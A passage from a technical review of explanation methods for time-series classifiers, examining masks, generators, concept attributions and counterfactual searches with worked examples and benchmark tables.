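Neither term works well for explaining a classifier. The second can take a lot of data to estimate for long series, and it counts bits rather than steps. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, most of a series consists of coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and a later step contains their sum plus some noise. The label depends only on whether that later step is above a threshold, so a good mask would mark only that step. But its value is continuous and so carries infinitely many bits, which means that marking all the coin flips instead scores better under the bottleneck.

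The first term allows a mask to reveal the label without showing the evidence for it. Take a long series of random values, each 1 or −1, where the label is 1 if the value at one particular step is positive and 0 otherwise. An explainer could show a −1 from another step whenever the label is 1, and a 1 from another step whenever the label is 0. The value shown then predicts the label perfectly, even though it never comes from the step that determines the label.

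TimeX++ therefore replaces the first term with a check on the original classifier, $D_{\mathrm{JS}}(F(x),F(\tilde x))$, where $\tilde x$ is a new series built with the help of the mask. It replaces the second term with a penalty that TimeX also uses:

$$L_{\text{mask}}=\sum_{t,c}\Big[\pi_{t,c}\log\frac{\pi_{t,c}}{r}+(1-\pi_{t,c})\log\frac{1-\pi_{t,c}}{1-r}\Big].$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the mask's keep probabilities and a fixed probability $r$. It is zero when every value has probability $r$ of staying. The cost per value is:

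| Keep probability | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if $r=0.5$ | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Cost if $r=0.1$ | 0.11 | 0 | 0.51 | 1.76 | 2.30 |

Liu and colleagues describe the penalty as favouring small masks in which each value is clearly kept or dropped. It does favour small masks at $r=0.1$, but they use $r=0.5$ for every dataset except PAM. At that setting, the penalty is the same for keeping every value as for dropping every value, and it falls to zero when each value has a 50% chance of being kept. The derivation starts from a term that penalizes the mask's entropy, or uncertainty about which values to keep, but the entropy term changes sign partway through, so the final formula rewards that uncertainty.

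The penalty can still separate relevant values from irrelevant ones. Because the mask drops values at random, the network has to raise the keep probability of those the prediction depends on. Raising it for the others would increase the penalty without helping to preserve the prediction. The keep probabilities therefore rank the values, but the cutoff has to be chosen separately.

Another term penalizes jumps between neighbouring steps, for a series of $m$ steps and $d$ channels:

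$$L_{\text{con}}=\frac{1}{md}\sum_{c=1}^{d}\sum_{t=1}^{m-1}\big|\pi_{t,c}-\pi_{t+1,c}\big|.$$

A single block of 20 marked steps has two jumps, while 20 isolated steps have 40. Connected masks are easier to read, but the preference for them comes from the designer rather than the classifier. This preference also suits benchmarks whose planted patterns are unbroken stretches. Queen and colleagues attribute TimeX's high recall to its smooth masks. If a classifier used only the two edges of a level shift, as may have happened in Baer's synthetic study, the penalty on jumps would encourage the explainer to mark the steps between them as well.

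### Turning a masked series into a realistic one

To avoid off-distribution inputs without a surrogate, TimeX++ trains a small generator network $\Psi$. It first forms a reference series by filling the gaps with noise $b$, and the generator then produces a more realistic version:

$$\tilde x^{\,r}=M\odot x+(1-M)\odot b,\qquad \tilde x=\Psi(M,x).$$

The training minimizes

$$L=D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(F(x),F(\tilde x)\big)+\alpha\,(L_{\text{mask}}+\lambda L_{\text{con}})+\beta\,(L_{\text{real}}+L_{\text{ref}}).$$

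$L_{\text{real}}$ is the KL divergence between the real and generated series, and $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the mean squared difference between $\tilde x$ and the noisy reference. Liu and colleagues call TimeX++ a black-box method because it doesn't copy the classifier. But gradient descent on this loss requires access to the classifier's derivatives as well as its outputs.

The generated series do resemble the data more closely. On SeqComb-MV, their KL divergence from the real series is 0.038, compared with 0.721 when gaps are filled with noise and 0.739 when they are filled with zeros.

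### Results

The table gives AUPRC for a Transformer classifier. In LowVar, the class depends on which of two channels contains a low-variance stretch and on whether that stretch has a mean of 1.5 or −1.5.

| Dataset | Integrated Gradients | Dynamask | TimeX | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.752 | 0.220 | 0.832 | 0.891 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.576 | 0.442 | 0.712 | 0.847 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.330 | 0.314 | 0.688 | 0.759 |
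| LowVar | 0.869 | 0.139 | 0.867 | 0.947 |
| ECG | 0.418 | 0.328 | 0.472 | 0.660 |

*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, the extended version of August 2026, repeats these attribution results unchanged and adds a counterfactual mode, which a later section covers.

TimeX++'s lead over TimeX is less certain for other classifiers. With a convolutional network on ECG, the extended version lists 0.640 for TimeX and 0.673 for TimeX++, but Queen and colleagues had reported 0.784 for TimeX. On FreqShapes, it lists 0.749 for TimeX and 0.913 for TimeX++, compared with the 0.994 that Queen and colleagues had reported for TimeX. TimeX's original published score is therefore higher than TimeX++'s on both datasets. With a recurrent network on SeqComb-MV, TimeX did not converge and scored 0.130, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.237 and TimeX++ scored 0.405.

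Liu and colleagues also replaced the top-ranked 10 percent of values in five real datasets and measured how well the classifier then performed. A lower score means a better explanation. When the values were replaced with the mean, TimeX++ scored 0.717 on PAM, TimeX 0.749 and Dynamask 0.778. On Boiler the scores were 0.385, 0.563 and 0.808, in the same order. When the values were replaced with zeros, TimeX++ and Dynamask were almost level on PAM, at 0.775 and 0.777. But the zero-replacement results seem to contain copying errors. TimeX has the same result on both Wafer and Freezer, 0.4646 ± 0.0574, and TimeX++ on Boiler has the same result as Dynamask on Epilepsy, 0.3612 ± 0.0725.

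The most informative results come from removing one part of TimeX++ at a time:

| Part removed | FreqShapes | SeqComb-MV | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.891 | 0.759 | 0.660 |
| Check on the classifier's prediction | 0.225 | 0.095 | 0.621 |
| Binary masks | 0.779 | 0.727 | 0.615 |
| Realism term | 0.830 | 0.748 | 0.642 |
| Reference term | 0.194 | 0.069 | 0.152 |

Only one term in the loss, the check on the prediction, involves the classifier. Without it, the explainer cannot learn what the classifier uses, and its score on the synthetic datasets falls sharply, as expected. On ECG it still scores 0.621, well above TimeX, Integrated Gradients and Dynamask, which all use the classifier. The other terms may favour the QRS complex by themselves. Noise is hardest to predict where heartbeats vary most, so keeping those values lowers the reference term.

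Whatever the cause, TimeX++'s lead on ECG, the largest relative gain in the results table, is very weak evidence of faithfulness.

### When part of the evidence is enough

Under the OR rule from the first section, a mask over either bump or both preserves the prediction. The mask a learned explainer produces depends on the penalty.

Suppose the mask keeps or drops each bump as a whole and $r=0.5$. The prediction is lost only if the mask drops both bumps. The table compares two ways of limiting that risk.

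| Chance of losing the prediction | Mark both bumps equally | Mark one, leave the other at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.68 each, cost 0.14 | 0.80, cost 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.90 each, cost 0.74 | 0.98, cost 0.60 |

With a tolerance of 10 percent, the explainer gets a lower loss by marking both bumps than by marking one, so the explanation shows all the evidence. Reducing the tolerance to 1 percent makes marking only one bump the lower-loss option, and the other bump then gets the same score as the background, even though the classifier is the same. A user who sees only the second explanation would wrongly conclude that the unmarked bump doesn't matter.

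Keep-only tests can't detect this omission, because they measure the same property that the explainers are trained for. Queen and colleagues used such a test on real data, replacing the lowest-ranked values and measuring how well the classifier still performed. Remove-only tests penalize the omission, which may partly explain why TimeX++ scores far below Integrated Gradients on Jang and colleagues' cumulative test.

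### What the generator can put back

The generator receives the full series as well as the mask, so it can copy evidence from the unmarked part into the new series. The classifier will then make the same prediction whichever part the mask marks. High realism doesn't rule this out, because an exact copy of the input would be perfectly realistic.

Only the reference term discourages the generator from copying the input, by pulling the unmarked part of the series towards noise. When Liu and colleagues removed this term, AUPRC on SeqComb-MV dropped to 0.069, close to the score of a random ranking. They attribute the drop to the generator having no reference to work from. Copying would also produce this drop, because without the reference term nothing in the loss ties the generated series to the mask.

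The full method increases the penalty for copying but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a standardized series of 200 steps has a bump of height 2 across 10 steps, and the mask leaves it out. Restoring the bump in full adds $10\times 2^2/200=0.2$ to the reference term. Restoring it at a quarter of its height adds only 0.0125, and a classifier might still respond to the smaller copy.

This also affects a flood-warning case study, in which Liu and colleagues argue for TimeX++ on the grounds that the classifier performs better on its generated series than on TimeX's. A generator that copied unmarked evidence would have the same advantage. One could test for copying by keeping the mask and the marked values fixed and replacing the rest of the input with values from a series of another class. If the prediction for the generated series changed, the generator would be passing on information that the mask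 left out.

### Masks that encode the label

A mask can also reveal the label by its shape. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies explainers that train a mask generator together with a new predictor that receives only the masked input. The generator can classify the input itself and pass the label to the predictor through the positions it marks, the same kind of leak that affects ROAR. The paper proves that, when the input fully determines the label, marking one value is enough to do this if there are at least as many input values as classes. For example, a mask that marks one step of a 360-step ECG could encode 360 classes.

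Jethani and colleagues found such a code in L2X, an existing learned explainer. On images of handwritten digits, L2X marked one pixel per image, and its predictor still recognized 96.0 percent of the digits. To expose the code, they trained EVAL-X, a separate evaluator, on images with a random half of the pixels hidden. Random masks leave no code to learn, as in F-Fidelity, so their own explainer, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random masks. INVASE is another existing method, and BASE-X is a control that resembles REAL-X but trains the generator and predictor together.

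| Explainer | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Random guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time, so the pixels L2X selected revealed almost nothing about the digits themselves. The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X shows that most of the problem comes from joint training. ROAR wouldn't detect this problem, because its retrained network could learn the same code.

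Joint training can also cause an explainer to omit a feature that determines which other features matter. In three synthetic datasets, the sign of one variable determined which of two formulas produced the label. REAL-X always marked that variable. L2X marked it in only 24 to 62 percent of cases, because the predictor could already infer the formula from which other variables L2X chose. However, REAL-X made more false marks than INVASE, for example 10.7 percent against 1.3 percent on one dataset.

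Liu and colleagues point out that TimeX could have the same problem, because its surrogate trains together with the mask generator. Its masks can't consist entirely of a code, though, because they overlap well with most of the planted patterns and, in the keep-only test on Boiler, preserved the original classifier's performance 27.8 percent better than Dynamask's did. The original classifier never trained on the masks, so a code would not have helped it. A partial code could still have made it less necessary for TimeX to mark all the evidence.

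Liu and colleagues argue that TimeX++ avoids leakage because it leaves the classifier unchanged. But TimeX++ trains its generator together with the masks, so the generator could learn to translate a code in the mask into a pattern the classifier recognizes. For instance, a mark at the start of an ECG could lead the generator to draw an abnormally wide spike. A remedy based on Jethani and colleagues' work would be to train the generator beforehand on random masks, show it only the marked values, and then freeze it. The generator could still infer missing evidence from the marked values, but it couldn't learn a code or copy from the unmarked part.

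EVAL-X would need two changes to test explanations of a time-series classifier. The evaluator should learn to predict the classifier's outputs instead of the true labels, so that it measures what the marked values reveal about the classifier. The random masks should also hide whole stretches of the series. If each step has an independent 50 percent chance of staying visible, a mask hides all of a given 20-step wave about once in a million draws. The evaluator would then almost never train on a series with the whole wave missing, although it would have to evaluate such series.

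## What changes when an explanation is stated in concepts?

A concept explanation names the property of the signal that the classifier responded to, whereas a mask shows only where the classifier responded. For example, a mask over the QRS complex shows a cardiologist which part of the signal the classifier used, but the classifier may have responded to the height of the spike, its width, the steepness of its sides or the time since the previous spike. These are different reasons for a label, and all of them could produce the same mask.

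Some properties of a time series, such as its trend, don't belong to any single time step. Take the series $x=(-2,-1,0,1,2)$ and a classifier whose score is the slope of the best-fitting straight line. The slope is a weighted sum of the values, with weights $(-0.2,-0.1,0,0.1,0.2)$, so the score is 1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give the steps attributions of 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. These are correct and add up to 1, but a heat map of them would highlight the two ends and leave the middle blank, which could suggest that the classifier detects separate features at the start and end. An explanation stated in concepts would be clearer here, because it could attribute the whole score to "trend".

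*C-SHAP for time series* (Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares two explanations of a network that predicts how long a jet engine will last from 100 cycles of pressure readings. KernelSHAP spread the attribution across the readings, while C-SHAP, which scores concepts, gave most of it to the trend.

### Present, encoded or used

A network may not encode a concept that occurs in the data, and it may encode a concept without using it for the prediction. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training images, 90 percent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 percent of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar did not change its prediction. Yet TCAV, a widely used method that measures how the class score changes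 along an internal direction associated with a concept, gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and class inflated the score.

Their remedy is to change the concept and observe the output. The Causal Concept Effect of a concept $C$ on a classifier $f$ is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\mid do(C=1)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\mid do(C=0)\big].$$

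Here $do(C=1)$ means that someone puts the concept into every series and leaves everything else alone, instead of selecting the series that already have it. Suppose we edit four heartbeats so that each has a narrow and a wide version, and record the probability of "abnormal":

| Heartbeat | As recorded | Narrow spike | Wide spike | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | narrow | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
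| 2 | narrow | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 | wide | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | wide | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average | | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The effect of a wide spike is 0.5. Without editing, we could only compare the two wide recordings, which average 0.75, with the two narrow ones, which average 0.15. That difference of 0.6 overstates the effect because the wide recordings, heartbeats 3 and 4, also look more abnormal in other ways.

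An effect of zero doesn't prove that the classifier ignores a concept. The concept might raise the output for half of the series and lower it for the other half. Redundant evidence also hides an effect, as with the OR rule in the first section.

### Clusters of internal activations

Concepts can come from the network itself. *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2025) describes a method that takes the internal signals from several layers of a convolutional network and stretches them to the length of the series. Each time step then has a list of numbers that describes how the network encodes it. ECLAD-ts clusters these lists, and each cluster is a concept with its own mask.

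The clusters show what the network encodes. ECLAD-ts estimates how much the network uses each concept by computing the gradient of the distance between the class scores, summing it over the time steps in the concept, averaging over series and dividing by the largest result. Concepts that help separate the classes score close to 1, and those that make the network's predictions less certain score close to −1.

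Holzapfel and colleagues tested ECLAD-ts on three synthetic datasets, with three kinds of network and ten training runs of each. They measured whether the masks matched the planted patterns and whether the matching concepts had high importance. ECLAD-ts assigned importance more accurately than three other methods on every dataset. On the dataset with two channels, it was the only method to match the planted patterns at all.

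In one of these datasets, class 0 contained a planted pattern and class 1 contained only background. A network with 100 percent accuracy encoded the pattern in separate clusters, but the concept with the highest importance score was the uninterrupted background. If the importance scores are right, the network classified series mainly by whether anything interrupted the background, though nobody tested this by editing the background.

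These importance scores may sometimes be wrong, because adding up gradients measures what happens when every step in the concept rises by the same small amount. For the slope classifier above, the gradients are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to zero. ECLAD-ts would therefore rate a concept covering the whole series as unimportant, even though the classifier's output depends entirely on that series. The image version of the method added up absolute values, which keeps the gradients from cancelling but loses their sign.

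### Segments generated from another class

*Explaining Time Series Classification Predictions via Causal Attributions* comes closer to the Causal Concept Effect. Its method, CausalConceptTS, divides a series into segments, such as the waves of an ECG, and replaces one segment at a time with generated versions. One generator has trained only on the class in question, for example patients with a heart attack, and another only on a baseline class, usually healthy people. The effect for a single series is

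$$\mathrm{ITE}=\log_2 \bar f_{\text{own class}}-\log_2 \bar f_{\text{baseline}},$$

where each $\bar f$ is the average output over many generated versions. If the classifier's average probability of a heart attack is 0.8 with the patients' version of the segment and 0.2 with the healthy version, the effect is 2, because the probability is four times as high.

The paper compares the class-based effects with a simpler attribution, which uses one generator trained on all classes and compares its output with the original prediction. The two sometimes have opposite signs. For the T wave in one ECG lead, the simpler attribution was negative and the class-based effect was positive, and the same happened with precipitation in a drought classifier. The paper prefers the class-based effects because they agree better with the medical and meteorological literature, which is evidence that they are plausible.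 In doing so, it assumes that the classifiers have learned the true relationships.

The two attributions also measure different things. The class-based effect describes what the class typically looks like rather than what a particular series contains. Suppose the whole series is a sine wave with an amplitude $a$ between 0 and 2, the classifier outputs $a/2$, and amplitudes above 1 form the positive class. If amplitudes are spread evenly within each class, the average output is 0.75 for positive series and 0.25 for negative ones, so the class-based effect is $\log_2 3\approx 1.58$. A series with an amplitude of 1.2 gets the same value as one with an amplitude of 2, because both terms of the formula replace the recorded segment.

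The simpler attribution does use the recorded amplitude. If 80 percent of the series are positive, the average output is 0.65. A positive series with an amplitude of 1.2 has an output of 0.6, so its attribution is slightly negative. The paper calls this change of sign unnatural, but the negative sign correctly shows that the amplitude is below average.

### Shapelets

A shapelet is a short pattern that helps to distinguish the classes. Huang and colleagues' method, ShapeX, learns a small set of shapelets by sliding candidates along the training series. It favours shapelets that predict the labels, closely match some part of each series and differ from one another. In a new series, ShapeX treats the stretches that resemble a shapelet as segments and computes a Shapley value for each. It replaces a removed segment with a straight line between its endpoints, which avoids sudden jumps.

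On four synthetic datasets, ShapeX's AUPRC was on average 58 percent higher than the next-best method's. On heartbeats, with the QRS complex as the reference answer, ShapeX scored 0.723 and TimeX++ scored 0.660. Huang and colleagues also ran a keep-only test on 112 UCR datasets, in which ShapeX had the highest average score at every level of replacement.

The keep-only result is better evidence than the ECG result because it depends on the classifier's behaviour. The ECG result may have little to do with the classifier. When Huang and colleagues skipped the Shapley values and scored each step by its resemblance to the shapelets, AUPRC was still 0.698. ShapeX learns its shapelets from the true labels, so this version never queries the classifier, yet it beats every competing method. The ECG results of TimeX++ had the same weakness.

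Huang and colleagues describe ShapeX's Shapley values as causal effects on the model's prediction. This is true in the sense that ShapeX changes the input and measures the response, but the same is true of any Shapley method that does this. ShapeX measures the effect of replacing a segment with a straight line, and a different replacement could give a different result.

### Parts of a decomposition

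C-SHAP, the method that found the trend in the engine data, splits a series into six components:

$$x=\text{trend}+\text{bias}+\text{scale}\times(\text{slow changes}+\text{variance}\times\text{fast changes}).$$

Bias is the average level, scale is the largest swing, and variance describes how the size of rapid fluctuations changes over time. To remove a concept, C-SHAP replaces its component with the same component from a training series, puts the series back together and queries the model. Six concepts give only 64 combinations, so C-SHAP can calculate the Shapley values exactly. The only formal requirement is that the six original components together reproduce the original series.

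Jutte and colleagues applied C-SHAP to networks that recognize standing, walking, sitting and lying from a sensor above the knee. C-SHAP ranked bias and scale as the most important concepts, which makes sense because posture changes the angle of the sensor and walking causes large swings. They did not run a removal test or use planted patterns, so this result too is evidence of plausibility.

The choice of decomposition also affects the explanation. For one recording, the explanation based on the six-part decomposition ranked scale (the size of the swings) first. A wavelet decomposition, which separates a series into levels of detail, has no component for scale. The explanation based on it ranked the coarse outline highest and gave little weight to the rapid oscillation, probably because the decomposition divided scale among several components. Both explanations can be faithful to the same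 classifier, but a reader of the second would not learn that scale mattered.

*ConceptCF* (July 2026) uses the same components to build counterfactuals. It starts from the most similar training series of another class, then repeatedly mixes and mutates components. It keeps the candidates that stay close to the original, change few concepts and receive a new label with high confidence. In one example, a recording labelled "Walk" would have been labelled "Sit" if its scale had been smaller and its bias shifted.

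The paper proves that the method always finds a counterfactual, because the starting series already has another label and the search never discards its best candidate. The counterfactual is true of the classifier, which does assign the new label to the altered series, but it shows only that the changes together are enough to change the label. A user could undo the changes one at a time to check whether each is needed.

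In tests on five datasets, ConceptCF changed between one and two of the six concepts on average and ranked first for making few changes. However, the ranking is based on different units, because the paper counts changed concepts for ConceptCF and changed points or stretches for the other methods. Changing the scale counts as one change for ConceptCF but can alter every point.

### GRAIL and the choice of replacement

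*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines named regions with generated replacements. In an ECG, the regions are the P wave, the QRS complex, the T wave and the flat stretches between them. GRAIL describes each region by features such as its level, trend, scale and peak. It then computes Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players in groups, so that the values of a region's features add up to the region's value. If the classifier also uses the patient's age or sex, GRAIL gives these values on the same scale.

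When a feature is missing, GRAIL draws a value for it from normal series. A Gaussian process, a model of random smooth curves, then generates a region that fits the features and joins the neighbouring regions. This takes about 18 seconds per heartbeat. A variant called GRAIL-AUTO finds the regions automatically.

Menadjiev and colleagues explained InceptionTime classifiers on six datasets. Synth contains planted patterns, and Mixed adds extra variables such as a shortcut to the label. ECG consists of single heartbeats with five classification tasks. LUDB is a set of ECGs for detecting left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. The last two are FordA and Wafer. They compared GRAIL with twelve baselines:

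- WindowSHAP (two versions), TimeSHAP and GroupSegment-SHAP, which compute Shapley values for parts of a series;
- TS-MULE (two versions) and LIMESegment, which fit a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the series;
- Dynamask, C-SHAP, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the input.

Each explanation was tested by removing the regions and calculating the correlation between a region's importance and the change in the output. This was done once with a neutral replacement and once with regions from the generator. The table gives the results for GRAIL and the best baseline.

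| Dataset | Generated: GRAIL | Generated: best baseline | Neutral: GRAIL | Neutral: best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth | 0.872 | −0.114 (Dynamask) | −0.184 | 0.568 (Integrated Gradients) |
| Mixed | 0.921 | 0.646 (GroupSegment-SHAP) | 0.219 | 0.385 (KernelSHAP) |
| ECG | 0.828 | 0.662 (KernelSHAP) | 0.374 | 0.517 (WindowSHAP) |
| LUDB | 0.657 | 0.463 (WindowSHAP) | 0.535 | 0.611 (KernelSHAP) |
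| FordA | 0.864 | 0.093 (LIMESegment) | 0.048 | 0.410 (TS-MULE) |
| Wafer | 0.542 | 0.113 (gradient × input) | −0.079 | 0.335 (WindowSHAP) |

GRAIL or GRAIL-AUTO ranks first on all six datasets with the generated replacement, but on none with the neutral one. With the neutral replacement, GRAIL falls from first place to last on Synth, and eight of the twelve baselines score higher than GRAIL on ECG. These results contradict Menadjiev and colleagues' own statement that GRAIL still wins on real data under the neutral replacement.

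They explain the baselines' advantage under the neutral replacement as "teaching to the test", since many of these methods compute their attributions with similar replacements. The same objection applies to GRAIL, which computes its attributions with generated regions and scores best when the test also uses them. In a separate run on Synth, switching GRAIL's generator from the Gaussian process to a small neural network lowered its score with generated regions from 0.662 to 0.610 and raised its score with the neutral replacement from −0.092 to 0.335.

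The scores don't show which method is most faithful, because GRAIL's generated regions are not clearly realistic. Menadjiev and colleagues found that the generator's uncertainty estimates were inaccurate on both Synth and ECG. When given the correct regions, the generator fitted Synth worse than ECG, yet GRAIL's lead is much larger on Synth.

Stronger evidence comes from age, a concept that needs no generator. The LUDB classifier receives age as a number separate from the ECG, so age can be changed without altering the signal, and a method that explains only the signal would miss its effect. GRAIL gave age more importance than any region of the ECG, including the QRS complex, and ranked it first for 62.5 percent of the 40 recordings. When Menadjiev and colleagues set only the age to a typical value, the log-odds of the prediction moved by 1.15 on average, close to age's average attribution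 of 1.27.

### Missing concepts and concepts that change together

The main objection to concept explanations is that they can only use the concepts in a fixed vocabulary. If a classifier relies on the interval between heartbeats and the vocabulary has no concept for rhythm, the explanation credits whichever concepts vary with that interval, such as slow or fast changes in the signal. Shapley values make this hard to notice because they always divide the whole change in the output among the available concepts.

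GRAIL's named features don't reproduce a region exactly, so the method treats the remainder as an extra player with its own attribution. On FordA, the named features received only 18 percent of the total attribution. Their share rose to about half with a generator that produces rougher curves. Users can tell from a large remainder that the vocabulary is missing something, but not what it is missing.

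Another approach is to extract the concepts from the network itself, as ECLAD-ts does with clusters and other methods do with sparse autoencoders. This can reveal concepts that no expert would have listed, but someone still has to interpret them. Holzapfel and colleagues also found that the results were sensitive to the number of clusters.

A second objection is that changing one concept may alter others. The Causal Concept Effect assumes that everything else stays fixed, and Goyal and colleagues note that this can fail, for example when two concepts exclude each other. In the heart, a faster rhythm also brings the T wave closer to the main spike. Changing only the rhythm creates a heartbeat that no patient would have, but if the T wave moves too, we can't tell which change affected the output.

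Small edits to a heartbeat can show what a classifier responds to even if the resulting heartbeat is impossible, but larger edits bring back the problem of off-distribution inputs. Generators make the edits more realistic, but they change several things at once. When CausalConceptTS replaces a QRS complex, it may alter the height, slope and shape together, so the effect can only be attributed to the whole segment. It can't alter the width, because it keeps the length of each segment fixed. The paper acknowledges that this is a problem for left bundle branch block, in which the QRS complex is wide, and suggests combining neighbouring segments.

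A generator can also learn the correlations that the edit was supposed to break. Goyal and colleagues warn that a generator used to add a bicycle to a photograph might also add a car if the two often appear together. Measuring the other concepts again after each edit would help detect such changes. If widening the spike has also raised the T wave, a user can restore the T wave and query the classifier again, or report one effect for both changes.

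## Does training with counterfactuals find the evidence a classifier needs?

A mask that selects only one bump preserves the prediction under the OR rule but omits the other bump. Finding such omissions requires changing the series and checking whether the prediction changes. Counterfactual methods do this by searching for a changed series that the classifier labels differently. Researchers first showed these counterfactual series to users and have recently begun using them to train explainers.

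### How a search finds a counterfactual

Many methods start from the same objective. For a series $x$ and a target class $y'$, they look for the series $x'$ that minimizes

$$\ell\big(F(x'),y'\big)+\lambda\,d(x,x').$$

The first term is small when the classifier assigns $x'$ to the target class, the second is the distance between $x'$ and the original, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight.

Schlegel and Seidl sort the search methods into six families. Optimization-based methods minimize the objective directly, usually with the classifier's gradients. Evolutionary methods mutate and recombine candidates. Instance-based methods find a similar series from another class and copy parts of it. Latent-space methods search among the compressed codes of a generative network. Segment-based methods change only whole stretches of the series, such as shapelets. Hybrid methods combine these approaches.

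An unrestricted search can flip the label with changes that look like noise. Suppose a classifier computes the log-odds that a 1,000-step ECG is abnormal as a weighted sum of its values. An abnormal wave has a height of 2 over 20 steps, each with a weight of 0.1, so it adds 4 to the log-odds. The other 980 steps have weights of 0.02 or −0.02. If these steps contain only noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, their contributions mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.3.

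The search looks for the smallest Euclidean change that lowers the log-odds by 4. It reduces each wave step by 0.68 and shifts every other step by 0.14 in whichever direction lowers the log-odds. The abnormal wave keeps two thirds of its height. Two thirds of the effect comes from these small shifts to the other steps, which hardly influenced the original prediction. Flattening the wave would also work, but the Euclidean distance would be 8.9 instead of 5.2.

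The jittered series correctly shows that the classifier would change its label, but it reveals a weakness rather than the evidence behind the prediction. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* calls such results adversarial noise and attributes them to searches that can change any part of the series. The result also depends on the distance measure. If the search minimizes the sum of absolute changes, the best solution for this classifier alters only the wave.

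### What the usual scores measure

*Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on 13 UCR datasets using the standard scores: how often the label flipped, how far the series moved, and how unusual it was according to three outlier detectors fitted to the training data. The paper's own method trains a generator once instead of searching anew for each series. It flipped about 95 percent of labels and produced series that the detectors rated as realistic, but it changed the series more in total than methods that edit it directly. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) measures realism by the average distance to the nearest real series, after stretching the series in time to align them.

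None of these scores establishes faithfulness. Any series that the classifier assigns to the other class counts as a flip, even an unrelated recording. The method CoMTE replaces whole channels with those of a training series from another class, so it replaces a single-channel series entirely. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* tested it on FreqShapes and ECG, where it flipped every label by changing 100 percent of the values. The result is realistic because it is a real series, but the user can't tell which of the many differences changed the label. A small distance doesn't rule out the jitter described above. The realism scores don't depend on the classifier, so a series gets the same score whichever model it is meant to explain.

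A counterfactual can do well on all three scores and still mislead. Suppose a classifier uses only the width of the main spike, and patients with wide spikes usually also have an altered T wave. A realistic counterfactual would correct both the spike and the T wave, and a user would reasonably conclude that the classifier uses the T wave. As with ConceptCF, undoing one change at a time would show which changes were needed to change the prediction.

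*Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues, 2025) tested whether counterfactuals keep their new label when noise is added. On ECG200, a small dataset of heartbeats, fewer than 40 percent of the counterfactuals from two methods, TSEvo and NG-CF, kept it when the noise had 0.4 times the standard deviation of the series. The original series kept the correct label more than 65 percent of the time even with three times as much noise.

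Some fragility is expected, since a search for a small change stops near the boundary between the classes. But if that boundary were roughly straight, noise would return only about half of the counterfactuals to their old class. If fewer than half keep their new class, this suggests either that they lie in small regions of that class, as adversarial noise can, or that the noise itself pushes series towards one class. The noise's own push probably explains some of the low survival rate. When Chukwu and colleagues used weaker noise, the classifier's confidence rose for these two methods' counterfactuals aimed at class 1 and generally fell for the others.

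### Showing a counterfactual or training with it

A counterfactual meant for users has to be understandable, so it makes sense to ask people about it. *GenFacts* (Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2025) generated counterfactuals for radar recordings of gestures and for handwritten letters. These were 18.7 percent more plausible than those of earlier methods and received the highest interpretability scores in a human study. A counterfactual that users are supposed to act on must also describe something they can do. Chukwu and colleagues point out that patients can become more active but can't change their ECG.

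A counterfactual used only to train an explainer shows how the prediction responds when a particular part of the series changes. People don't need to read it, but it should still be realistic enough for the classifier's output to be meaningful. The method must also track what it changed, or it can't assign the effect to the right part. TimePNS, described below, trains its explainer this way, and TimeSAE, the subject of the next section, does so through a counterfactual loss.

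*Self-Interpretable Time Series Prediction with Counterfactual Explanations* (Yan and Wang, 2023) describes an earlier system, CounTS, that makes counterfactuals part of the classifier. CounTS explains only its own predictions, not those of a classifier that someone else has already trained. It first infers hidden background variables, such as a patient's age, from the series and the prediction. It holds them fixed and follows the gradient to an input that would produce the target label. Suppose a model uses breathing and age to predict that a 60-year-old is awake. An ordinary search might reach "deep sleep" by changing the patient's age to 50, whereas CounTS looks for a breathing pattern that would produce that label at 60.

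Yan and Wang tested CounTS on synthetic data in which only the first six of twelve inputs affected the label. They divided the total change in the relevant inputs by the total change in the irrelevant ones, so a ratio of 1 means the search changes both groups equally. Plain gradient search on an ordinary classifier flipped 77.96 percent of labels with a ratio of 1.21, and CounTS flipped 70.28 percent with a ratio of 1.33. The improvement is small, since about 57 percent of the change falls on the relevant inputs with CounTS, compared with 55 percent for plain search. The comparison also assumes that neither trained network uses the irrelevant inputs, though either might.

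### Confining the change to a mask

The counterfactual half of TimeX++, which *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* added in August 2026, restricts where the search can make changes. One network produces a binary mask $M$, another proposes changes $E$, and the counterfactual is

$$x'=x+M\odot E.$$

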